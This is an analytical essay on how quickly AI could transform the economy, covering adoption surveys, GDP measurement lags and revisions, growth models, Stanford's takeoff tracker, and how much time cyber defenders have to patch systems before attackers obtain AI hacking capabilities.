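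Adoption is also a poor guide to output. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey typically used AI for only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of respondents felt more productive, but only 37 percent saw any effect on profit, about the same share as a year earlier. (Profit is an imperfect measure too, because competition can force a more productive firm to pass its savings on to customers.) In May, 65 percent of employees at organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked.

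This pattern would fit firms adopting AI without reorganizing work around it, much as factories once bought electric motors but kept the central shaft. In the McKinsey survey, one group of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the group contains only 92 people, and well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

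### Whether the lag will shrink

Unlike electric motors, AI might be able to do some of the reorganizing that its adoption requires. Much of that work is writing software, documenting procedures and training staff, which AI can already help with. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. The share of large companies scaling up their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller organizations doing so stayed at 22 percent.

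Adoption may be speeding up as well. In the first half of 2025 it matched what American firms had predicted, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). By late 2026 it was 2.3 percentage points above what they had predicted six months earlier. Larger effects have come more slowly than managers expected. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 percent later reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organization can absorb. AI can write a new procedure in minutes, but managers still have to approve it and employees have to follow it.

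These surveys mostly capture the effects of models older than the coding agents of late 2025. None measures how long firms take to produce more after adopting AI, or whether that time is falling. They are good evidence that the lag has been long, but only weakly indicate how long it will be for AI that can carry out a reorganization by itself.

If AI learned to do everything, the bottlenecks would disappear and Hanson's mechanism would apply. Extra output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce still more output and do research that makes all the workers more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu find that most standard growth models then predict explosive growth. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given near-complete automation, and consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. They also warn that this prediction applies the models far outside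 the conditions in which economists have tested them.

This contradicts Jones and Tonetti less than it seems to, because growth explodes in their model too once machines can do the last few tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes the bottlenecks. The speed of automation matters just as much. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

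The formula for the ceiling on output shows how much growth depends on how fast AI takes over tasks. With an elasticity of one half and unlimited machines, if AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent in the first year and by only 4 percent in the fiftieth, when people still do half the tasks. Growth reaches 21 percent in the ninetieth year, and the ninety-eighth is the first year in which output at least doubles. If AI instead takes over 10 percent of tasks each year, output grows by 23 percent in the first year, while people still do nine-tenths of the tasks.

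A higher elasticity also weakens the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily American firms substitute capital for labor. Those estimates may be too high for this purpose because, as Jones and Tonetti explain, the elasticity between capital and labor differs from the elasticity between tasks when firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

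Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. With an elasticity of one half, AI could do that by taking over just 0.7 percent of the work. The executives' forecasts could be badly wrong, but output would rise rapidly only if AI took over work many times faster than they expect.

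## How GDP figures are compiled, published and revised

Firms can produce more with AI for months before the increase appears in official figures. This statistical lag, the time between economic activity and a reliable official figure for it, adds to the diffusion lag. The United States publishes its GDP figures fairly quickly, so its latest quarter gives an idea of how short the delay can be.

### From the first estimate to the last

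The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles GDP from surveys, government records and data from private companies. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, published on October 29, 2026, put growth from July to September at 3.4 percent. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, published on November 25, raised the figure to 4.3 percent.

Both are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the economy kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Within the quarter, output grew 0.84 percent on the first estimate and 1.06 percent on the second. BEA's second estimate of output was about 0.2 percent higher than the one it made a month earlier, and annualizing turned that into a difference of almost a percentage point in the growth rate.

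The first GDP estimate comes out before much of the data exists, so BEA fills the gaps with assumptions and replaces them later. The most complete sources, such as tax records, can take years to arrive, as BEA (2026) explains in a review of its reliability.

| Time after the quarter ends | What BEA publishes | For July-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 days | First estimate | 3.4% |
| About 60 days | Second estimate | 4.3% |
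| About 90 days | Third estimate, with a breakdown by industry | Due in late December |
| Every fall | Annual update covering about five years | From 2027 |
| About every five years | Comprehensive update, with changes of method | Later |

If an AI product began raising output on July 1, the effect could first show up in GDP figures almost four months later. The breakdown by industry, which might suggest where the extra growth came from, would take almost six months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have doubled by the time the GDP figures came out and tripled by the time the industry breakdown did.

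The most complete data take much longer. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the September 30 update would revise figures back to the start of 2021. The update would add tax returns for 2023, but even preliminary returns for 2024 were not ready. BEA received detailed data on 2023 business income about 33 months after the year ended. If AI time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, as METR estimates, they grew about 200-fold in those 33 months.

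### How far the figures move

BEA often revises its growth estimate for a quarter in one direction and then the other. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), it cut its estimate for January to March from 2.0 percent to 1.6 percent. The estimate was back up to 2.1 percent by August, when BEA published *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the annual update raised it to 2.5 percent. On the same day as the annual update, BEA raised its estimate for April to June from 1.5 percent to 2.2 percent in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

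By contrast, BEA revised its estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 downward. Quartz reported that BEA had halved its first figure to 0.7 percent, and BEA later lowered it to 0.5 percent. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows 0.2 percent.

| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | As of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October-December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
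| January-March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April-June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| July-September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | – | 4.3% |

The first estimates showed the economy growing at nearly the same pace in the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but the current figures for growth in those quarters differ by two percentage points.

These revisions are somewhat larger than usual. From 2000 to 2024, the third estimate differed from the first by an average of 0.52 percentage points, according to BEA, and the average difference has more than halved since 2010-14. BEA (2021) calculated that the second estimate has a 90 percent chance of falling between 0.94 points below the first and 1.14 points above it. The November revision of 0.9 points was near the top of that range.

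Revisions of this size are far too small to hide a four-year doubling in progress, but they make it hard to see one beginning. How much that matters depends on how fast AI output is growing. In the two-part economy described earlier, AI's contribution stands out from ordinary revisions in the year it first adds two percentage points to growth. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts about 4.3 years after the beginning of that year, so an observer who waits for the year to end and the first estimate to come out still has more than three years' warning. If AI output grows 7.5-fold a year, the doubling starts after two years, and the observer has 11 months' warning.

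### Productivity and the 2025 shutdown

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. On November 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent from July to September. After BEA raised its output figures, BLS revised this to 4.9 percent on December 8, in *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). That is the fastest growth in six years, but quarterly figures are volatile. Over the past four quarters productivity rose 2.4 percent, just above its average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. In manufacturing it fell slightly over the same period.

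Drawing conclusions from provisional data is risky, as an example from early 2026 shows. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity had grown 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent. He believed that earlier investments in AI were beginning to raise productivity. Forecasters at the time expected GDP growth of 3.7 percent for the fourth quarter, but BEA's first figure was 1.4 percent. In March, BLS put productivity growth for the year at 2.1 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). That was still above the previous decade's average, but by only about half as much as Brynjolfsson had estimated.

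Total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, according to BLS's *Productivity News Releases*. This is the part of output growth that additional labor and capital don't account for. A boom in AI investment could raise labor productivity without raising total factor productivity, because each worker would have more equipment.

It takes longer to find out whether productivity is rising fastest in the industries that use AI most. BLS published its 2025 figures for total factor productivity by major industry in November 2026. It did not publish the 2023 figures for detailed manufacturing industries until June 2026.

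Political disruption can add to these delays. The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, and the Productivity Institute notes that third-quarter productivity figures came out two months late as a result. BEA had planned its third estimate of that quarter's GDP for December 19, but published a replacement on January 22, in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026). The next quarter's third estimate was still 13 days late, nearly five months after the government reopened. ARY News' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate* describes the shutdown as the main reason for the economic slowdown at the end of 2025.

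### Adding up the world

Christiano's test requires a GDP figure for the whole world, which arrives later and is less precise than the figure for the United States. Many countries publish later than the United States, and some publish only annual figures. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund estimate the missing figures.

Statisticians estimating world GDP also have to convert every country's output into one currency. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but about 15 percent at purchasing power parities, which allow for differences in what money buys in each country. Suppose AI made the American economy grow 50 percent in a year while everyone else grew 3 percent. World output would grow by about 15 percent at market exchange rates and 10 percent at purchasing power parities. The parities rely on international price surveys that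 take years to process. The World Bank published the results of the 2021 survey in May 2024.

### Research valued at cost

Statisticians value most goods at the price buyers pay. Nobody buys the research an AI company does for itself, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost to produce. They treat in-house software the same way.

Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on researchers and $1.5 billion on computing for their experiments. AI then multiplies the researchers' effective labor tenfold, which is roughly what Cotra estimated for Anthropic. If the company keeps the same staff and computing budget, its research still adds about $2 billion to GDP. If it halves its research staff, the measured value of its research falls by $250 million, however much more it discovers.

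Valuing AI research at cost also gives a lower figure than any valuation Christiano considered. In the national accounts, an hour of in-house coding that costs 30 cents with AI adds about 30 cents, even if the company would have paid a person $30 for it. A very large research uplift could therefore have almost no effect on GDP until the company sold a better product.

A similar problem arises when statisticians estimate the output of a service from the number of people who provide it. In the 2026 update, BEA planned to estimate the quantity of investment advice from the industry's employment data. If AI let each adviser serve twice as many clients, such a measure would not directly count the extra advice.

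GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of free or very cheap products. Stanford HAI (2026) reports an estimate that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year of consumer surplus (value beyond what they paid) from generative AI. That is roughly half a percent of American GDP, so this omission can't explain why growth has not risen sharply.

### Data centers and imported chips

A data center adds to GDP while it is being built. GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if the computers are never used.

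Subtracting imports only removes the foreign goods that statisticians have already counted under investment. It doesn't mean that imports make the economy smaller, though people sometimes read it that way. The chips still add to world output, because they count as production in the country that made them. The whole $10 billion therefore counts for Christiano's test, although the AI has done no work.

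In the third quarter of 2026, investment and imports both rose. Brown attributes part of the upward revision to business investment driven by the AI build-out and software. Another measure, the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, much faster than GDP. It doesn't subtract imports, so it includes spending on imported chips. Faster growth of this kind is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but much weaker evidence of what AI is already producing.

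### When prices collapse

Growth is hard to adjust for price changes when some prices fall much further than others. The post *Paul Christiano’s definition of slow takeoff may be too narrow* points out that if AI made half of a basket of goods extremely cheap and barely affected the other half, measured output would hardly depend on how far those prices fell.

Suppose people spend $50 on things AI can make, such as software, and $50 on things it can't, such as live concerts, with every unit costing $1. AI then cuts the price of software to 10 cents, while the price and number of concerts stay the same. The original basket now costs $55. If people still spend $100 in total, dividing that by the basket's new cost gives 1.82-fold growth in output. If software instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and output grows almost 2-fold. People buy a thousand times as much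 software in the second case as in the first, but measured growth is almost the same.

BEA doesn't use a fixed basket like this. It uses a Fisher index:

growth = √(growth at old prices × growth at new prices)

When software becomes 10 times cheaper, people get 500 units for their $50. At the old prices, output has grown from $100 to $550, or 5.5-fold. At the new prices, it has grown 1.82-fold, as before. The Fisher index grows by √(5.5 × 1.82), or 3.2-fold. If software becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the index grows 100-fold, so the objection is much weaker against this index.

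It regains its force if people don't want that much software, for example if they only ever buy twice as much as before and so spend much less on it.

| Software purchases | Index | Software 10 times cheaper | Software 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in proportion to the fall in price | Fixed basket | 1.82-fold | 2.00-fold |
| Rise in proportion to the fall in price | Fisher | 3.16-fold | 100-fold |
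| Double | Fixed basket | 1.09-fold | 1.00-fold |
| Double | Fisher | 1.28-fold | 1.22-fold |

In the last row, people end up with the same goods in both columns, but measured growth is lower where the price of software falls further. This is because an increase in the quantity of software gets less weight as software becomes cheaper.

The order of events also affects measured growth, even when the economy starts and ends with the same prices and quantities, because BEA links each period to the next with new weights. Output grows by 50 percent if people double their software purchases before the price falls 10,000-fold, but by only 0.01 percent if they double them afterwards.

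### Measured growth after full automation

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that for similar reasons even full automation would have an ambiguous effect on measured growth. With frequently updated weights, real growth is approximately

growth = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + …

where σ is a good's share of spending and *g* is the growth rate of its quantity. A new good can therefore lower growth while making everyone better off. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and produces 5 percent more of it each year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People can only enjoy so much food, so they gradually spend more of their money on music. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, with music as well, but growth falls from 5 percent towards 1.

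The usual argument that full automation makes growth explode starts with robots that can build more robots. If each robot can build *A* robots a year, and the economy devotes a share *s* of its output to building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of *sA*. With *A* = 5 and *s* = 20 percent, it doubles every year. Trammell thinks the eventual limit is far higher, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But robots this versatile would also invent new goods, and people might keep shifting their spending to whatever was newest and still scarce. Anyone with a computer can already have unlimited copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but GDP keeps growing at the same rate.

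The previous section's bottlenecks come from tasks that AI can't do. Trammell's mechanism could hold growth down even if machines did everything, but only if the new goods grow more slowly than the old ones, and nobody knows whether they would. He considers the argument for explosive growth powerful. The middle half of his probabilities for peak growth under full automation, which leaves out the more extreme outcomes, runs from roughly 10 to a trillion times today's rate. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold.

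Combining these possibilities, Trammell gives about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. Ten times 3 percent is 30 percent a year, so on his odds the one-year doubling in Christiano's test may well never happen, even if AI transforms the world. He thinks GDP works well for comparing countries or following one country through a recession, and that it may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world will seem to change. But he objects to using it to compare possible futures with very different technologies.

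### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Since no single series is reliable, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, follows 12 of them. Its Transformation Tracker, launched in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker, looks for signs of explosive growth driven by AI in American economic data. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity".

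Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of Nordhaus's tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of computing in the capital stock. It leaves out productivity growth missing from official accounts, because nobody regularly measures that growth. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, which might rise early in a takeoff and fall later.

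To label an indicator, the lab goes through three steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 in which the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 level on that trend.
3. It compares the indicator's actual average over the past year with the same average in the simulations.

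A value higher than in 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. Values in the bottom fifth count as evidence against takeoff, and all others are neutral.

In *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff" as of May 2026. Seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. In the July update, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild evidence.

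| Evidence, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and related equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; capital's share of the final price of electronics, counting the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

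The two supply-chain indicators track how close machines are to reproducing without human labor. If capital's share for electronics reached 100 percent, none of the price would pay for human work at any stage, from the mine to the finished chip.

If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be labeled mild or strong evidence by chance, and 0.6 would be labeled strong. In July, six were labeled mild or strong, including two labeled strong. However, several indicators overlap, and the simulations hold each one near its 2010 level, so a series that kept climbing at its old pace can be labeled strong evidence. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing a long upward trend. It chose this method because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence too. That is reasonable for a tracker of gradual automation, but a trend that began long before modern AI is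 weak evidence that AI is causing a takeoff.

One of the strong indicators also has the problem that research is valued at cost. If AI companies spend more on computing for their own research, the measured stock of software and research can grow even if the research fails.

Averaging over a year makes the tracker less sensitive to noise, but slower to show a change in growth. If output growth jumped from 2.5 percent to an annual rate of 10 percent and stayed there, the average would reach only about 4.4 percent after one quarter. It would take a full year to reach 10 percent, plus the month that BEA needs for its first estimate.

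## Time to harden defenses in a takeoff that counts as slow

A hospital or power company preparing for AI-assisted hacking needs to know how long it has before attackers get the AI. Growth in output doesn't answer that, and an index of AI capability answers only part of it. The relevant quantity is hardening time, the time defenders have between learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it:

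hardening time = date attackers can use the capability − date defenders learn of it

Defenses hold if hardening time is at least as long as the repair takes. Otherwise there is a shortfall:

shortfall = repair time − hardening time

Repair time ends when the fix is working on the systems that need it. If a programmer writes a patch in two weeks and the hospital installs it five months later, the repair took five and a half months. Hardening time is negative if attackers can use a capability before defenders know about it.

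### A worked timeline

The dates in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. World output doubles over the four years from 2028 to 2031, growing by 10, 15, 20 and 32 percent. It then grows by 50 percent in 2032 and doubles during 2033. The four-year doubling ends a year before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | The four-year doubling of world output begins |
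| January 1, 2030 | A company's internal model gains a dangerous hacking ability |
| April 1, 2030 | The company releases the model |
| Mid-October 2030 | Anyone can download an equally capable model |
| January 1, 2032 | World output has doubled |
| January 1, 2033 | The first one-year doubling begins |

Suppose repairs take 12 months and attackers have to wait for the downloadable model. If the company tells defenders on the first day, defenders have 9.5 months and fall 2.5 months short. If they find out when the company releases its model, they have 6.5 months and fall 5.5 months short.

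Defenders could also wait for a signal in the output figures, but GDP can't show that a particular model has learned to break into particular software. Growth has been rising since 2028, so by 2030 any government would know that AI was changing the economy and would have reason to worry about AI in general. At best, the new model might add visibly to growth. If customers produced more from the day of release, the first American figures for that quarter would come out at the end of July 2030. If that took them a year, the figures would come out in July 2031, long after the attackers had their model.

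| When defenders start repairs | Hardening time | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| When the internal model gains the ability | 9.5 months | 2.5 months |
| At release | 6.5 months | 5.5 months |
| First GDP figures after release, if output rises at once | 2.5 months | 9.5 months |
| The same figures, if output rises a year later | −9.5 months | 21.5 months |
| First figures showing that output has doubled in four years | −15.5 months | 27.5 months |

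The last three rows use the American publication schedule. World figures take longer, so the true shortfalls would be larger.

Even with a shortfall, if defenders repair systems at an even pace over the 12 months, they will have finished 79 percent of them when attackers arrive in the first case and 54 percent in the second. How much this helps depends on which systems are still unrepaired, because an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets may need only one that many other systems rely on.

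### Changing the delay and the repair time

If the company tells defenders at once, hardening time is the internal delay plus the six and a half months the downloadable model takes to follow. The table below shows the time to spare (+) or shortfall (−) in months.

| Internal delay | 3-month repairs | 6-month repairs | 12-month repairs | 24-month repairs | Takeoff label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
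| None | +3.5 | +0.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 | Slow |
| 1.5 months | +5 | +2 | −4 | −16 | Slow |
| 3 months | +6.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −14.5 | Slow |
| 6 months | +9.5 | +6.5 | +0.5 | −11.5 | Slow |
| 12 months | +15.5 | +12.5 | +6.5 | −5.5 | Slow |

Defenses are ready anywhere from 15.5 months early to 17.5 months late, and takeoff counts as slow in every case. If defenders find out only at release, the first row applies whatever the internal delay, because they can't start repairs before then. If repairs take 12 months and defenders are told immediately, the company would have to hold the model back for five and a half months for defenses to be ready in time.

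Holding a model back may gain less time than the table implies, because the table is based on the assumption that the makers of downloadable models start catching up only when the company releases its own model. That might be true if they learn from the released model's outputs. But if they would have built their version by mid-October anyway, a longer delay would give defenders no extra time.

A damaging attack or a late release would reduce output, which could in principle change the label. For that to happen, output would have to stay more than a quarter below its assumed path from late 2030 onward, so that the four-year doubling failed to finish in time. If output were 5 percent below that path, the doubling would finish about two months later, in early March 2032, and takeoff would still count as slow.

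### How soon attackers catch up

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it later or see what people do with it. Its release date is therefore a reasonable estimate of when most attackers can start using its capabilities.

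The six and a half months in the timeline is the midpoint of an estimate from October 16, 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks and matched where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had compared an earlier group of open models with closed ones and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

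In the worked timeline, if the company told defenders at once, a 10-month gap would give them 13 months, enough to finish repairs that take 12. A four-month gap would give them only seven. World output would be the same in both cases.

These gaps are averages over many tests, and results on individual tests can differ. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. That was better than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of turning real flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The sources also differ on whether open models lag more in hacking than in other skills. Epoch's general gap was four months in May, shorter than its October gap for hacking. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with a closed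 model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking.

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen them get access to closed models through illegal resellers. If attackers could get around the company's controls on the day of release, defenders in the timeline would have three months to harden their systems with immediate notice and no time without it, leaving them nine and 12 months short, respectively.

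Developers can also delay the release of open models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, while giving selected security partners access. A two-week delay would cut the smallest shortfall in the timeline from 2.5 months to about two. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking AI from malicious users. Even if that is right, a delay of a few months can give defenders enough time to finish a repair.

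### Patches reveal the flaws they fix

Giving defenders early access to a model has worked at least once. Anthropic gave Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with it. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes.

But users still have to install the new version. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), detailed bug reports normally stay private for several months after a fix, mainly to protect people who update slowly. This precaution now protects them less, because AI can work backwards from a patch to the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. Epoch tested GLM-5.3, which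 anybody can download, on Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Part of the repair happens in public, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. Suppose a 12-month repair consists of eight months of writing patches in private and four months of installing them. If attackers can build an attack within days of seeing a patch, they can hit the slowest users for almost four months, even if nobody would have found the flaw independently. Protecting those users depends mostly on installing patches faster.

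### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The same formula applies to a single software flaw if the dates refer to when defenders learn of it and when attackers can exploit it. In October 2026, for example, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

| Date | Event | Days since August 11 |
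|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one of the flaws | – |
| August 11, 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report that the flaw is exploitable | 0 |
| October 17 | First recorded attack attempts | 67 |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers leak | 70 |
| October 21 | PHP releases patches | 71 |
| By October 26 | Attacks succeed against a decoy server | 76 |
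| November 19 | PHP releases more patches, including one for an incomplete October fix | 100 |

Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the reports of August 11 made the problem the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation, and these people eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

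Attackers still made their first attempts before the patch was ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates those attempts to October 17, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one that day. If hardening time ended then, it lasted 67 days. The patch took 71, so it was four days late, not counting the time needed to install it. But an attempt doesn't prove that attackers had a working method. If hardening time ended with the first success on the decoy instead, the patch was ready up to five days early.

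Neither count includes installation, and some of the repair took longer. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw became public two days after the October release, and that PHP scheduled a fix for November 19. The updates released that day fixed seven critical vulnerabilities, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that servers running PHP 8.1 or older get no official fix, so their owners have to move to a newer version.

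The foundation had known about the underlying problem for much longer. In 2024 its developers theorized that attackers might exploit it, but found no concrete way to do it. Every proposed fix risked breaking something else, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't settle on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure. Counting from 2024 adds about two years to both hardening time and repair time, but the shortfall remains four days, because early notice helps only if it makes defenders finish sooner.

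By October 26 one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, but nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real system, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The decoy was deliberately easy to attack, but the head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had an unpublished attack that worked on ordinary servers, so anyone with enough skill could probably have exploited the flaws. The difficulty of writing a reliable attack may have protected most sites in those first days, and AI could reduce that difficulty.

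The PHP project took 71 to 100 days to patch one group of related flaws after giving them priority, which doesn't establish that a wider repair takes 12 months. A model with a new hacking ability could expose flaws in thousands of programs at once, but different teams can fix many of them in parallel. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (reported by Martin, 2026, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Nobody has measured how long repairs would take worldwide, which depends on the slowest systems that matter.

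### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks that the British agency had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out a break-in, originally made for testing a client's defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agents were faster and more thorough than people, and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

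This is the best evidence that a lack of time to harden defenses was not the problem in 2026. Organizations have known for years how to fix weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between programs, but they hadn't done so. Routine maintenance would have stopped most of these attacks, and learning about a new model three months earlier might have changed nothing.

The finding covers only attacks that the agency saw, and these tools are easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future ones might be harder to detect. A rise in attacks may also take time to notice. On November 3, Martin reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of attack, but they are a reason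 not to take a month with few reported attacks as proof of safety.

By December the capability behind the next attacks was already visible. On December 1 the agency published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, even though its designers had planted no flaw in it. It also reports that the NCSC wants organizations to install patches within hours. If open models follow in six and a half months, attackers could download a model with similar capability around the middle of June 2027. A 12-month repair that started on December 1 would finish about five and a half months too late, the same delay as in the timeline where defenders learn of the capability at release. Organizations that already patch within hours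 would have much less to do.

### A fast takeoff with years of notice

The opposite combination is possible too. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent a year until the end of 2032, because AI can't yet do a few essential tasks or the law keeps it out of most jobs. The obstacle then disappears and output doubles during 2033, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

Suppose also that in January 2028 researchers show governments convincingly that models will soon be able to break into common software, and governments start repairs. Attackers still get the capability in mid-October 2030, so defenders have 33.5 months, and repairs that take 12 months finish with 21.5 months to spare. The economy doesn't jump until more than two years after attackers get the capability.

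| World output | Label | When defenders start repairs | Result with 12-month repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles over four years, then in one | Slow | January 2030 | 2.5 months short |
| Doubles over four years, then in one | Slow | January 2028 | 21.5 months to spare |
| Grows 3% a year, then doubles in one | Fast | January 2030 | 2.5 months short |
| Grows 3% a year, then doubles in one | Fast | January 2028 | 21.5 months to spare |

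Defenders can therefore start hardening before a capability exists, if the warning is specific enough to act on. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If the forecast is right, operators who started work that month would have at most 24 months to prepare. The agency did not wait for AI to accelerate economic growth before giving this warning.

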